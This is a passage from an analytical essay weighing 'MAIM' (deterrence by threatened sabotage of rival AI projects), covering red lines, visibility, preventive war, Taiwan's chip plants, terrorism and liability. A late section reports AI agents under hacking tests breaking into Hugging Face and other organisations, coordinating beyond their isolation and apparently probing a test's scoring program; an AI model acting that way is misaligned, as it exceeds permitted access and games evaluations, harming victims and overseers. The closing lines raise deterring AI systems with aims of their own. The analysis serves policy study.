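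Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI. They say its rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time. Hendrycks and Khoja say a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence by most projections, which they think is plenty of time to respond. A few months might be enough for a government that had already prepared its cyberattacks and agreed on when to use them, but very little for one that did not yet understand what a recursion was.

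Governments may not have long to prepare. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects AI to start automating AI research soon and to improve much faster within the next year or two (Christiano 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

A government may prefer to wait even when sabotage is worthwhile. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% and a cyberattack would work half the time, so attacking now is worth 4 (20 minus 16). In six months, the government will learn from better intelligence that the true chance is either 70% or 10%, with equal probability. If a cyberattack will still work half the time, the government can wait and attack only if the chance is 70%. An attack would then be worth 19 (35 minus 16). Since there is a 50% probability of that case, waiting is worth 9.5, compared with 4 for attacking now.

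But suppose the rival is moving its computers into bunkers, perhaps only to protect itself from thieves, and in six months a cyberattack will work only 30% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (21 − 16) = 2.5, so the government does better to attack now, even though it would have better evidence later.

### Making the regime more stable

This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the superpowers left their cities exposed so that each could still threaten the other. States would leave their data centres exposed under MAIM for the same reason. Data centres are therefore better compared to cities than to bombers, which Wohlstetter wanted each side to protect so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

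Other measures would make sabotage less likely to start a war. States could tell each other in advance which responses to expect, and escalate gradually. Barnett and Scher add that states should agree on ways to de-escalate, and could make clear that any strikes would hit only data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres built far from cities, so that fewer people would die if one were bombed. This lowers *E*, but also makes a strike easier to justify and so somewhat more likely.

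Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to let each other see more of their AI projects, eventually through inspections. Better information would prevent some attacks on harmless projects. It would also help assure a developer that its rivals will leave it alone if it stays below the red line.

Barnett and Scher would also lengthen breakout times by having countries dismantle some data centres and chip factories, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. This works best if countries do it early. Once an AI system can automate AI research, a country might break out quickly even with few chips, so states might have to delete their most capable systems as well. This would be hard to verify, because a copy of an AI system is much easier to hide than a warship.

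Barnett and Scher say that for this arrangement to work, an AI project's security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the AI, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage the project. Such a level of security may exist, because those governments are far better at hacking than most terrorists. But it would be hard to maintain, because each act of sabotage shows the victim a weakness to fix. Barnett and Scher worry that states could eventually run out of sabotage methods that work.

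### A more modest claim

By September 2025, Hendrycks was defending MAIM more modestly. He and Khoja called the comparison with MAD a teaching device and argued that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by whether it meets the conditions for nuclear deterrence. They also said MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

They now say that MAIM could be useful even if it failed to stop a determined state from pursuing superintelligence. The threat of sabotage might push that state towards less dangerous methods than recursion. The state would also have to divert money from research to defences. If it kept going despite warnings and minor sabotage, its rivals would know that it was not interested in compromise.

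These would be real benefits, and the weaker claim is easier to believe. But if a state continues after several warnings, its rivals must either launch a serious attack or accept that their threats were empty. The more clearly they have spelled out how they would escalate, the more embarrassing it is to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would go this far if it expected such a strong response.

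### Variants of the proposal

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario closely resembles MAIM, but they see it mainly as a possible step towards an international halt. In the sabotage scenario, they rate the risk of war high and the risk of losing control of AI medium. They rate both risks low under a halt and high if the United States races to build superintelligence first. These ratings are their own judgments, and they already favoured a halt.

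They also warn that easing the rivalry between states would remove only one motive for racing. Even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither would seek dominance, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and either might lose control of it. They therefore want states to create an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, using the monitoring that states build for sabotage.

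Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, want the United States to have coercive tools ready to enforce a slowdown deal with China. They told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that they expect an AI disaster with many deaths to push the two countries' leaders into negotiating one. This avoids having to make a threat credible before anyone has seen a disaster, but it means waiting for a disaster and hoping that it is small enough to recover from.

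Several states could also deter together. They might put most of the chips used for advanced AI in a few shared sites and let a minority of members, say three out of ten, switch the chips off. Under ordinary MAIM, any state with the means can sabotage a project on its own. If ten states can do so, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them attacks it. If three must agree, the chance of a mistaken shutdown falls to about 1%.

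Requiring more states to agree makes mistaken shutdowns rarer still, but it also makes a real danger easier to miss. Suppose each of the ten has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous project. At least three will recognise it 99% of the time, but at least six will do so only 63% of the time. In practice, allies share intelligence and would share its errors, so the states' judgments would not be independent and the chance of a mistaken shutdown would probably be higher than 1%. A shared switch also works only on chips connected to it. If a member kept a large number of unconnected chips at home, the others would have to go back to threatening sabotage.

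## Would the threat of sabotage hold, and what would it cost?

Critics of MAIM soon argued that states could not see enough of each other's AI projects to make it work, or agree on what to forbid. They added that sabotage might not stop a determined rival, and that attacking a nuclear power could start the war MAIM was meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025. In several of their replies, they argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous with or without MAIM. That is probably true, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would make the race safer.

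### Seeing what a rival is doing

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that governments might watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

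Governments could misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order an attack. If they missed a new Chinese model design, China might win that race before they reacted. Arnold also fears a spiral like the one Schelling described between a householder and a burglar. Each side would expect an attack as soon as its rival thought it was close to superintelligence, and would therefore attack first.

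Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a government's spies recognise 80% of the real bids but also mistake 10% of the harmless projects for bids. For every 100 projects, they will raise about 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of the alarms are correct. In the earlier example, a cyberattack was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 32%. An alarm would not quite justify a cyberattack, even if every real bid ended in disaster.

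Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would cause trouble in any race, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and other ways to improve it. Inspections could help a lot. If they cut the share of harmless projects that look like bids from 10% to 2%, an alarm would be right 68% of the time.

Inspections would be hard to get. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a colleague of Barnett and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out a circular problem. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but they cannot make a precise threat until they can see what their rivals are doing. They could threaten something else the rival values, such as its ordinary industry, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist it.

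Espionage could partly make up for poor visibility, since security at AI companies is weak. But Arnold expects China to learn more this way than the United States will, because Chinese AI companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts a little. A state that sees less would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and letting a rival's real bid for AI dominance go ahead. Poor visibility therefore remains a serious objection to MAIM in its early years, when states would have to rely on spies alone.

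### Drawing the line

Abecassis objects that recursion, the red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, is about the latest point at which states could react. A country might soon go from having AI that writes software, which everyone permits, to having a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

Moving the line earlier is awkward too. A company that trains a model to program better usually also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to improve a model after training it. A foreign government would find all this even harder to judge from a distance.

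A developer could also advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. A government can judge its rival's total progress instead of the latest step, but it would still have to explain an attack to its allies and its own people, which is hard when little has changed recently.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague rules can still restrain people, pointing out that laws often use words like "reasonable" without defining them. They add that if other communication fails, a state can use early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

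Neither point is very convincing. A vague law works because a court eventually decides what it means and both sides usually accept the decision, but no court could rule on whether the United States had crossed China's red line. Covert sabotage, the first step on MAIM's ladder, can slow a project without anyone explaining it, but it is a poor way to tell a rival where the line is. The victim may mistake it for a software bug, and even a victim who recognises it may not know who did it or which activity the saboteur objects to.

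The dispute about warning time is harder to settle. Abecassis thinks a recursion could move too quickly for rivals to notice and respond, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Nobody has seen a recursion, so neither side has much evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if recursion turns out to be too late a trigger, the same monitoring could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins.

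Abecassis wants earlier red lines as well, drawn at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Outsiders can observe both long before anyone builds a superintelligence. His objection therefore counts strongly against relying on recursion alone as the red line, but not against every threat of sabotage. With an earlier line, states would also have to give up some useful AI.

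### Stopping a project or only slowing it

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that attacks would end a project. A developer can rebuild a data centre, move its training elsewhere, spread the work over many sites or put computers underground. MIRI adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training. If someone corrupts the model, the developers can go back to the last good copy.

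Abecassis has also seen this happen in tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He says he has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in an exercise. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend on how effective the organisers assumed sabotage would be.

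If sabotage often fails, a state may as well continue its project. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If, for example, dominance is worth 100, a project costs 10, and sabotage works 80% of the time, trying is worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage would have to work more than 90% of the time to make trying worse than giving up.

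A rival could make up the difference by adding a punishment. With sabotage that works 80% of the time, the state gives up if each successful attack also does more than 12.5 in other damage to it. But the rival would then have to hit things other than the AI project. Abecassis warns that this replaces deterrence by denial, which is fairly stable, with deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

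MAIM's supporters could give a better answer than Hendrycks and Khoja do, which is that sabotage may prevent dominance without stopping a project. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's AI, but not one that is slightly behind. If so, rivals only have to keep the leader from getting far ahead. If the leader is six months ahead and sabotage slows it by a third, a follower that keeps its own pace will catch up in 18 months. The follower could also steal the leader's model, which is probably easier than destroying it.

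This works only if the leader loses the most speed. If both sides slow by a third, the leader stays in front. Catching up also doesn't reduce the risk that somebody loses control of a superintelligence, because both countries are still building one. The objection is therefore much stronger against MAIM as a way to prevent loss of control than as a way to prevent one country from dominating the others.

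### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the victim can deter the sabotage. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They would also be bombing or hacking data centres over work that most of the world regards as normal business.

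Rehman and colleagues worry that poor intelligence could lead states to attack too early, and call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotaging its project is self-defence. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and expect opinion on sabotage to change too as governments understand the danger.

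They may be right about opinion, but that does not make an attack less likely to start a war. Their own example of a vague threat that works, the American warning of a nuclear response to cyberattacks, weakens their case. If that threat works, it should also deter a Chinese cyberattack on the power plants that supply American data centres, which is one of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder.

A limited attack might still be possible, because a cyberattack that damaged chips and killed nobody would be a weak reason to use nuclear weapons, and the victim might doubt that escalating was worthwhile. But both sides could think this way and be wrong, which is how brinkmanship fails. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead reject MAIM by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than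 MAIM without firm agreements about red lines.

A racing state would consider all these problems together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that its rival notices the project in time, a 50% chance that it then dares to attack, and a 50% chance that the attack works. The chance of being stopped is then about 18%, far below the 90% required in the earlier example. Five independent chances to stop the project would raise the figure to 62%, but they would probably not be independent, because a government too frightened to attack in March will probably still be too frightened in June.

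The threat would also deter governments only if they believed it. *Against racing to AGI* observes that MAIM works only if the main states already think an advanced AI project is dangerous enough for someone to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to spy on rival projects and prepare attacks. The means of sabotage would therefore probably exist, but political leaders would still have to decide to use them against a nuclear power.

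### Why a declining state might fight

A state that cannot stop its rival by sabotage may consider war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

War hurts both sides, so it is not obvious why they don't agree on a deal that reflects who would win. James Fearon gave one answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A state that is becoming stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The declining state may fight now because it cannot trust any deal about the future.

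In Fearon's model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, such as control of a region. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ from next year on. A war permanently decides who gets the benefit, and the declining state loses *c* by fighting. A benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit now.

- Fighting now is worth (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c* to the declining state.
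- Waiting is worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − *p*₂)/(1 − δ) − *c*]. The rising state can give up the whole benefit this year, but next year it will offer only as much as its rival could get by fighting.

Comparing the two shows that the declining state should attack if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

The left side measures the coming shift in power and the right side measures the cost of war. Suppose δ is 0.9, *p*₁ is 50% and *c* is 2, or two years of the whole benefit. The declining state then attacks if it expects the rising state's chance of winning to jump above about 58%. If that chance instead rises by one percentage point a year, the left side stays negative and the declining state has no reason to attack. Robert Powell emphasised in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival along the way, but a large and rapid shift does not.

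The formula applies only while fighting next year would still be better than giving up. In this example, if war costs more than 4, fighting now is worth less than the 1 the declining state could have this year by waiting. Then no shift in power, however large, would justify war. Since a nuclear war would cost far more than 4, the model seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers.

But it assumes that a state that waits will at worst get nothing. Leaders who fear a superintelligence may expect something much worse, such as the destruction of their country. Suppose they expect to lose 60 from domination and 50 from war, so that the original benefit hardly matters. To attack, they would have to put the chance of domination above 83% and be sure that war would stop the rival's project. Those conditions are demanding, but no longer impossible to meet.

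An AI lead could create the kind of shift in power Powell describes, because a recursion might turn a small lead into a large one within months. According to *Against racing to AGI*, preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI for domination. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might eventually help countries make binding commitments. That would remove part of the cause of preventive war, though probably too late for the race that produced the AI.

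Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack, they say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think leaders might risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

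This creates a problem for MAIM. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction will neither start a preventive war nor threaten sabotage. As they come to take it seriously, their threats become more credible, but war also becomes more likely.

### Taiwan's chip plants

A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would worsen this dispute and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

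A Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence could blockade Taiwan or destroy its chip plants without attacking American territory. This might look safer than bombing data centres in Texas, but the United States might fight to defend Taiwan. Either move could keep the United States from expanding its computing power over several years, but it would leave the chips already in American data centres untouched, so it could not stop a recursion that was already running. China would therefore have to act early, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

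Taiwan's chip plants are sometimes called a "silicon shield", on the theory that China would not risk destroying plants whose chips it depends on. In their 2021 article *Broken Nest*, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the plants if China invaded. This threat deters China only if losing the plants would hurt it a lot. American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips, many of which are made in Taiwan. If China believed that AI would decide the balance of power, and that the United States was using Taiwan's chips to pull ahead, it might see the loss of the plants as an advantage.

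On this reasoning, selling China more advanced chips gives it a stronger interest in keeping the plants running. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for example by conditionally allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. But those sales would also help China catch up, so American officials have to weigh a lower risk of war over Taiwan against a smaller American lead in AI.

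China might also attack Taiwan for political reasons unrelated to AI, since its claim to the island is much older than the current AI industry. An AI race could still make such a war worse. If American leaders thought the real target was their chip supply, they might respond more forcefully than they would to a dispute about sovereignty.

### What earlier governments did

The closest precedents for preventive attacks on AI projects are attacks on nuclear programmes. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be very dangerous, and in July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union might help to stop it. Khrushchev showed little interest. In 1964 Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, and that an attack would probably only delay China's programme.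 That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

This fits Fearon's condition, since the officials who expected a small shift in power saw little reason to go to war. But Kennedy had looked at the same programme and feared a much larger shift. If we know what leaders believe, the theory predicts what they will do, but beliefs about superintelligence vary at least as widely as beliefs about that programme did.

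Israel made the opposite choice in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders expected an Iraqi bomb to threaten their country's survival, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. But the raid may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that Iraq had not yet committed itself to a weapons programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. That programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

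Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the best precedent for covert sabotage. It broke centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war, which supports the idea that covert sabotage is relatively safe. However, MIRI says the worm probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have, and Iran soon replaced the broken ones.

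In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in by striking three of them, two with bunker-busting bombs and the third with cruise missiles. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

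Sabotage and a limited bombing campaign did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme, and they made it harder for outsiders to see what remained of the programme. By the end of February 2026, the United States was at war with Iran again, partly over the programme. This sequence is not encouraging for MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja had likened to American policy on Iran.

These cases suggest that states will attack a programme they fear, and that an attack usually delays it. They are much weaker evidence about whether China and the United States would attack each other's AI projects, because neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking China in 1964 even before China had a bomb. A data centre may also be easier to replace than a reactor, since companies around the world build data centres and anyone can buy most of the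 parts.

### What it would cost if it worked

If MAIM held, the two sides might avoid both a war over AI and the creation of a superintelligence, but the tabletop exercises suggest they would still sabotage each other constantly. This resembles the stability–instability paradox, with hacked training runs taking the role of border clashes between nuclear powers.

Each incident might be minor, but the risks add up. Suppose there are 20 incidents a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of leading to war. The risk of war is then about 2% a year, or 18% over a decade. If one in ten such wars turned nuclear, the risk of nuclear war from sabotage alone would be about 1.8% over the decade. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much MAIM reduces the risk of an even worse outcome.

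Secret sabotage could also cause miscalculation in an unrelated crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems, so both sides could expect to win. One advantage of nuclear deterrence is that each side can be fairly sure the other's weapons work. Years of successful cyber sabotage would gradually remove that confidence in anything that runs on software.

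Under MAIM, states are supposed to leave their AI projects visible, but the threat of attack gives them a reason to hide them. Arnold expects states to keep their projects strictly secret, and perhaps to spread false information that makes them look less advanced. A state also can't easily let a rival watch a project without helping the rival copy it. Two states could agree that limited spying was acceptable and still disagree violently about whether a particular spy was monitoring a project or stealing from it.

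Deterrence might make AI itself more dangerous, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that the overall effect is unclear. States under MAIM might train their best AI to outwit and overpower their rivals, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. But states would probably train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and MAIM would give researchers more time to make it safe.

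A delay would also postpone the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines. If these would prevent 5 million deaths a year, and MAIM delayed them by five years, the delay would lead to 25 million deaths, about 0.3% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. A reduction of that size would seem plausible to anyone who thinks superintelligence might well kill everyone, but less so to someone who finds the idea far-fetched. If the red line were narrow enough to let most medical AI continue, the delay would lead to far fewer deaths.

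Wildeford and Delaney raise another drawback, mainly for the leading country. By accepting MAIM, the United States would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. China would presumably see this as a benefit, which is one reason the two countries might never agree on what MAIM is worth.

States would probably bear these costs for only a limited time. Better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI. *Against racing to AGI* therefore expects deterrence to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. Eventually a developer might not need a huge data centre, which would leave its rivals with nothing large enough to watch or attack.

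### Compared with an open race

An unrestrained race has many of the same drawbacks. It also encourages secrecy, makes preventive war more likely and pressures developers to cut corners on safety. *Against racing to AGI* compares the alternatives by giving each outcome a number for its payoff to one country, and revises the numbers as the argument proceeds.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks and doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
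|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the numbers matters, so the one-in-three figure is an illustration. The middle column shows how much depends on cooperation. There, racing is still at least as good as holding back in every case, even though the race is more dangerous and the prize is less certain.

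Sabotage could change this without much cooperation. In the middle column, suppose a rival's sabotage stops a lone racer half the time. When it succeeds, the racer gets 1 and the rival gets 3. On average, racing alone is then worth 2, and holding back while the other country races is worth 1.5. Holding back is now better whatever the other country does.

Suppose the sabotage also has a 10% chance of starting a war that lowers each side's payoff by 10. Racing alone is then worth 1, and facing a lone racer is worth 0.5. A country should still hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. But if the war would lower each side's payoff by 30, sabotaging a lone racer leaves the other country with −1.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets by letting the racer win. Its threat therefore isn't credible, and both countries are back in the original race.

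The comparison therefore depends on how likely sabotage is to escalate and how bad the resulting war would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation, and they leave open whether states should try deterrence at all. That seems right. Covert sabotage used temporarily to slow AI development is easier to justify than a permanent policy of missile strikes, because it is less likely to start a war and a government can stop it if talks begin to work.

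An open race may also be the wrong baseline for judging MAIM. Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and say the idea of a race comes mainly from the United States. If they are right, some of the danger MAIM is supposed to remove does not exist yet. Preparing to attack Chinese data centres could help create it, because Chinese leaders would have reason to conclude that the United States was already racing and meant to stop them catching up.

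## Can terrorists, accidents and AI systems be deterred?

MAD and MAIM both rely on threats against governments, which have known locations and a country to lose. Terrorists, careless companies and AI systems are harder to threaten, each for a different reason.

### Terrorists and criminals

Punishment deters a crime when the chance of capture, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose an extortionist expects to gain 10 from an AI-assisted cyberattack and would lose 100 by going to prison. A 20% chance of capture deters him, but a 5% chance does not. The threat of prison would not deter someone who means to die in the attack, even if he were certain to be identified.

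Deterrence also has to work on far more people. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons. If AI enabled a million people to make a dangerous pathogen, and one in 100,000 of them wanted to, there would be ten potential attackers. A threat that deterred 90% of them would still leave one attacker.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends influencing the intentions of rival states but limiting the capabilities of terrorists. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed despite having trained scientists and plenty of money. These failures are better evidence than the gas attack that AI could make terrorists more dangerous, because they suggest the cult still lacked expertise that AI might supply.

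Lieber and Press's *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) found that investigators had identified who carried out roughly three-quarters of the terrorist attacks that killed 100 people or more. But a disease is harder to trace than a bomb. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the wrong scientist. It named another in 2008, after his death, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later said that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. American intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory.

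Hackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces that pointed to North Korea, but Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI could make cyberattacks harder to trace, and that attackers who expect to stay hidden will be bolder. This depends on how the attacker gets the AI. If attackers download a model and run it themselves, its developer has no record of what they do with it. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can see how its customers use it, which is how Anthropic was able to report in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations.

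A government can sometimes deter a terrorist's supplier instead. In 2008 the United States said it would hold any state accountable for helping terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. This threat makes sense for nuclear weapons, since few states can produce the material for a bomb. But a terrorist who can download a capable AI model does not need a state's help to get one.

Denial is more promising because it can stop people whom it does not deter. A company that sells DNA can refuse a dangerous order from a customer who has never heard of its screening. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes three kinds of barrier:

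- Governments would license sales of advanced chips and record each resale. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad.
- Companies would guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. States would agree not to allow the release of models with the skill of an expert virologist.
- Companies would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their answers, and check the identity of customers who need access to hazardous biology.

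Chip controls probably help least against a small group, because running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Protecting the weights matters more. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past a model's safeguards, a 20% chance of passing the identity check and a 20% chance of getting an order past a DNA supplier. If these are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 0.4%. Once somebody publishes the weights, the attacker can remove the safeguards and skip the identity check, which raises the chance to 20%.

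Publication is also irreversible, and capable models get cheaper to train every year. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that the barriers it proposes are temporary. It recommends that governments use the time to stockpile protective equipment and repair vulnerable power and water systems, so that an attack would do less harm.

### Accidents and carelessness

Although accidents are unintended, a company chooses how much to spend on preventing them. Suppose better containment for its AI tests would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The containment would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, so a company that had to pay for the damage would buy it.

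But a company worth $2 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of damage. The containment would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, so taking the risk would be cheaper. Liability is therefore weakest against the worst accidents, and it is useless against one that would leave no courts to enforce it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests adding punitive damages to smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. If one accident in 100 of some kind would cause $100 billion of damage, a court could add about $1 billion in punitive damages for each of the others.

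Liability can also help prevent terrorism indirectly, because AI developers fear lawsuits even if terrorists do not. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes presuming developers partly responsible when someone uses their AI to cause serious harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction.

Heavy penalties also give companies a reason to hide accidents, so the penalty for concealment should be much heavier. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that laws designed to hold humans accountable will fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. That prediction seems too strong while people at AI companies still decide what to train, test and release.

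### When a company's agents break in

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

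Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). AI companies' agents also entered an Australian government portal without permission that year. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

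Australia is an ally of the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A Chinese ministry that found a similar intruder in its network would have more reason to suspect an attack, because the skilled hacking would come from the computers of an American company that might also work for the Pentagon. Investigators could look at what the intruder targeted, whether it hid its tracks, and whether anyone used what it took. None of this would prove whether the intrusion was an attack, because an AI agent trying to pass a test may also go after sensitive data and hide what it is doing.

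A prompt confession would be better evidence. Suppose the ministry is initially 90% sure that a state is responsible. It estimates that companies would admit to half of their accidents within a week, and that a state would pretend to have had such an accident in only 2% of its attacks. The probability of a state attack then falls to about 26% if a company confesses within the week, and rises to about 95% if nobody does.

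A company can only admit to an accident it has noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government that had to respond within three days would have done so before OpenAI knew what had happened. Under MAIM, this delay could be especially dangerous if the victim were an AI developer, since the break-in would look like the start of a sabotage campaign.

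Governments could make intent matter less by agreeing to pay for damage whether or not it was deliberate. They already do this for satellites. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a satellite, or lets someone launch one from its territory, must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

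A similar rule for AI would make governments pay for break-ins by AI agents that run in data centres on their territory. Each government would then have a reason to supervise its companies, and a victim could demand compensation without accusing anyone of an attack. But a state might treat the payment as a cost of successful spying. The rule would therefore suit accidental damage better than stolen secrets, because compensation cannot make the information secret again.

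### Bargaining with AI systems

Developers can retrain or withdraw today's AI systems if they misbehave, so they do not need to deter them. Deterrence becomes relevant if a system has aims of its own, plans ahead, and is capable enough to resist.

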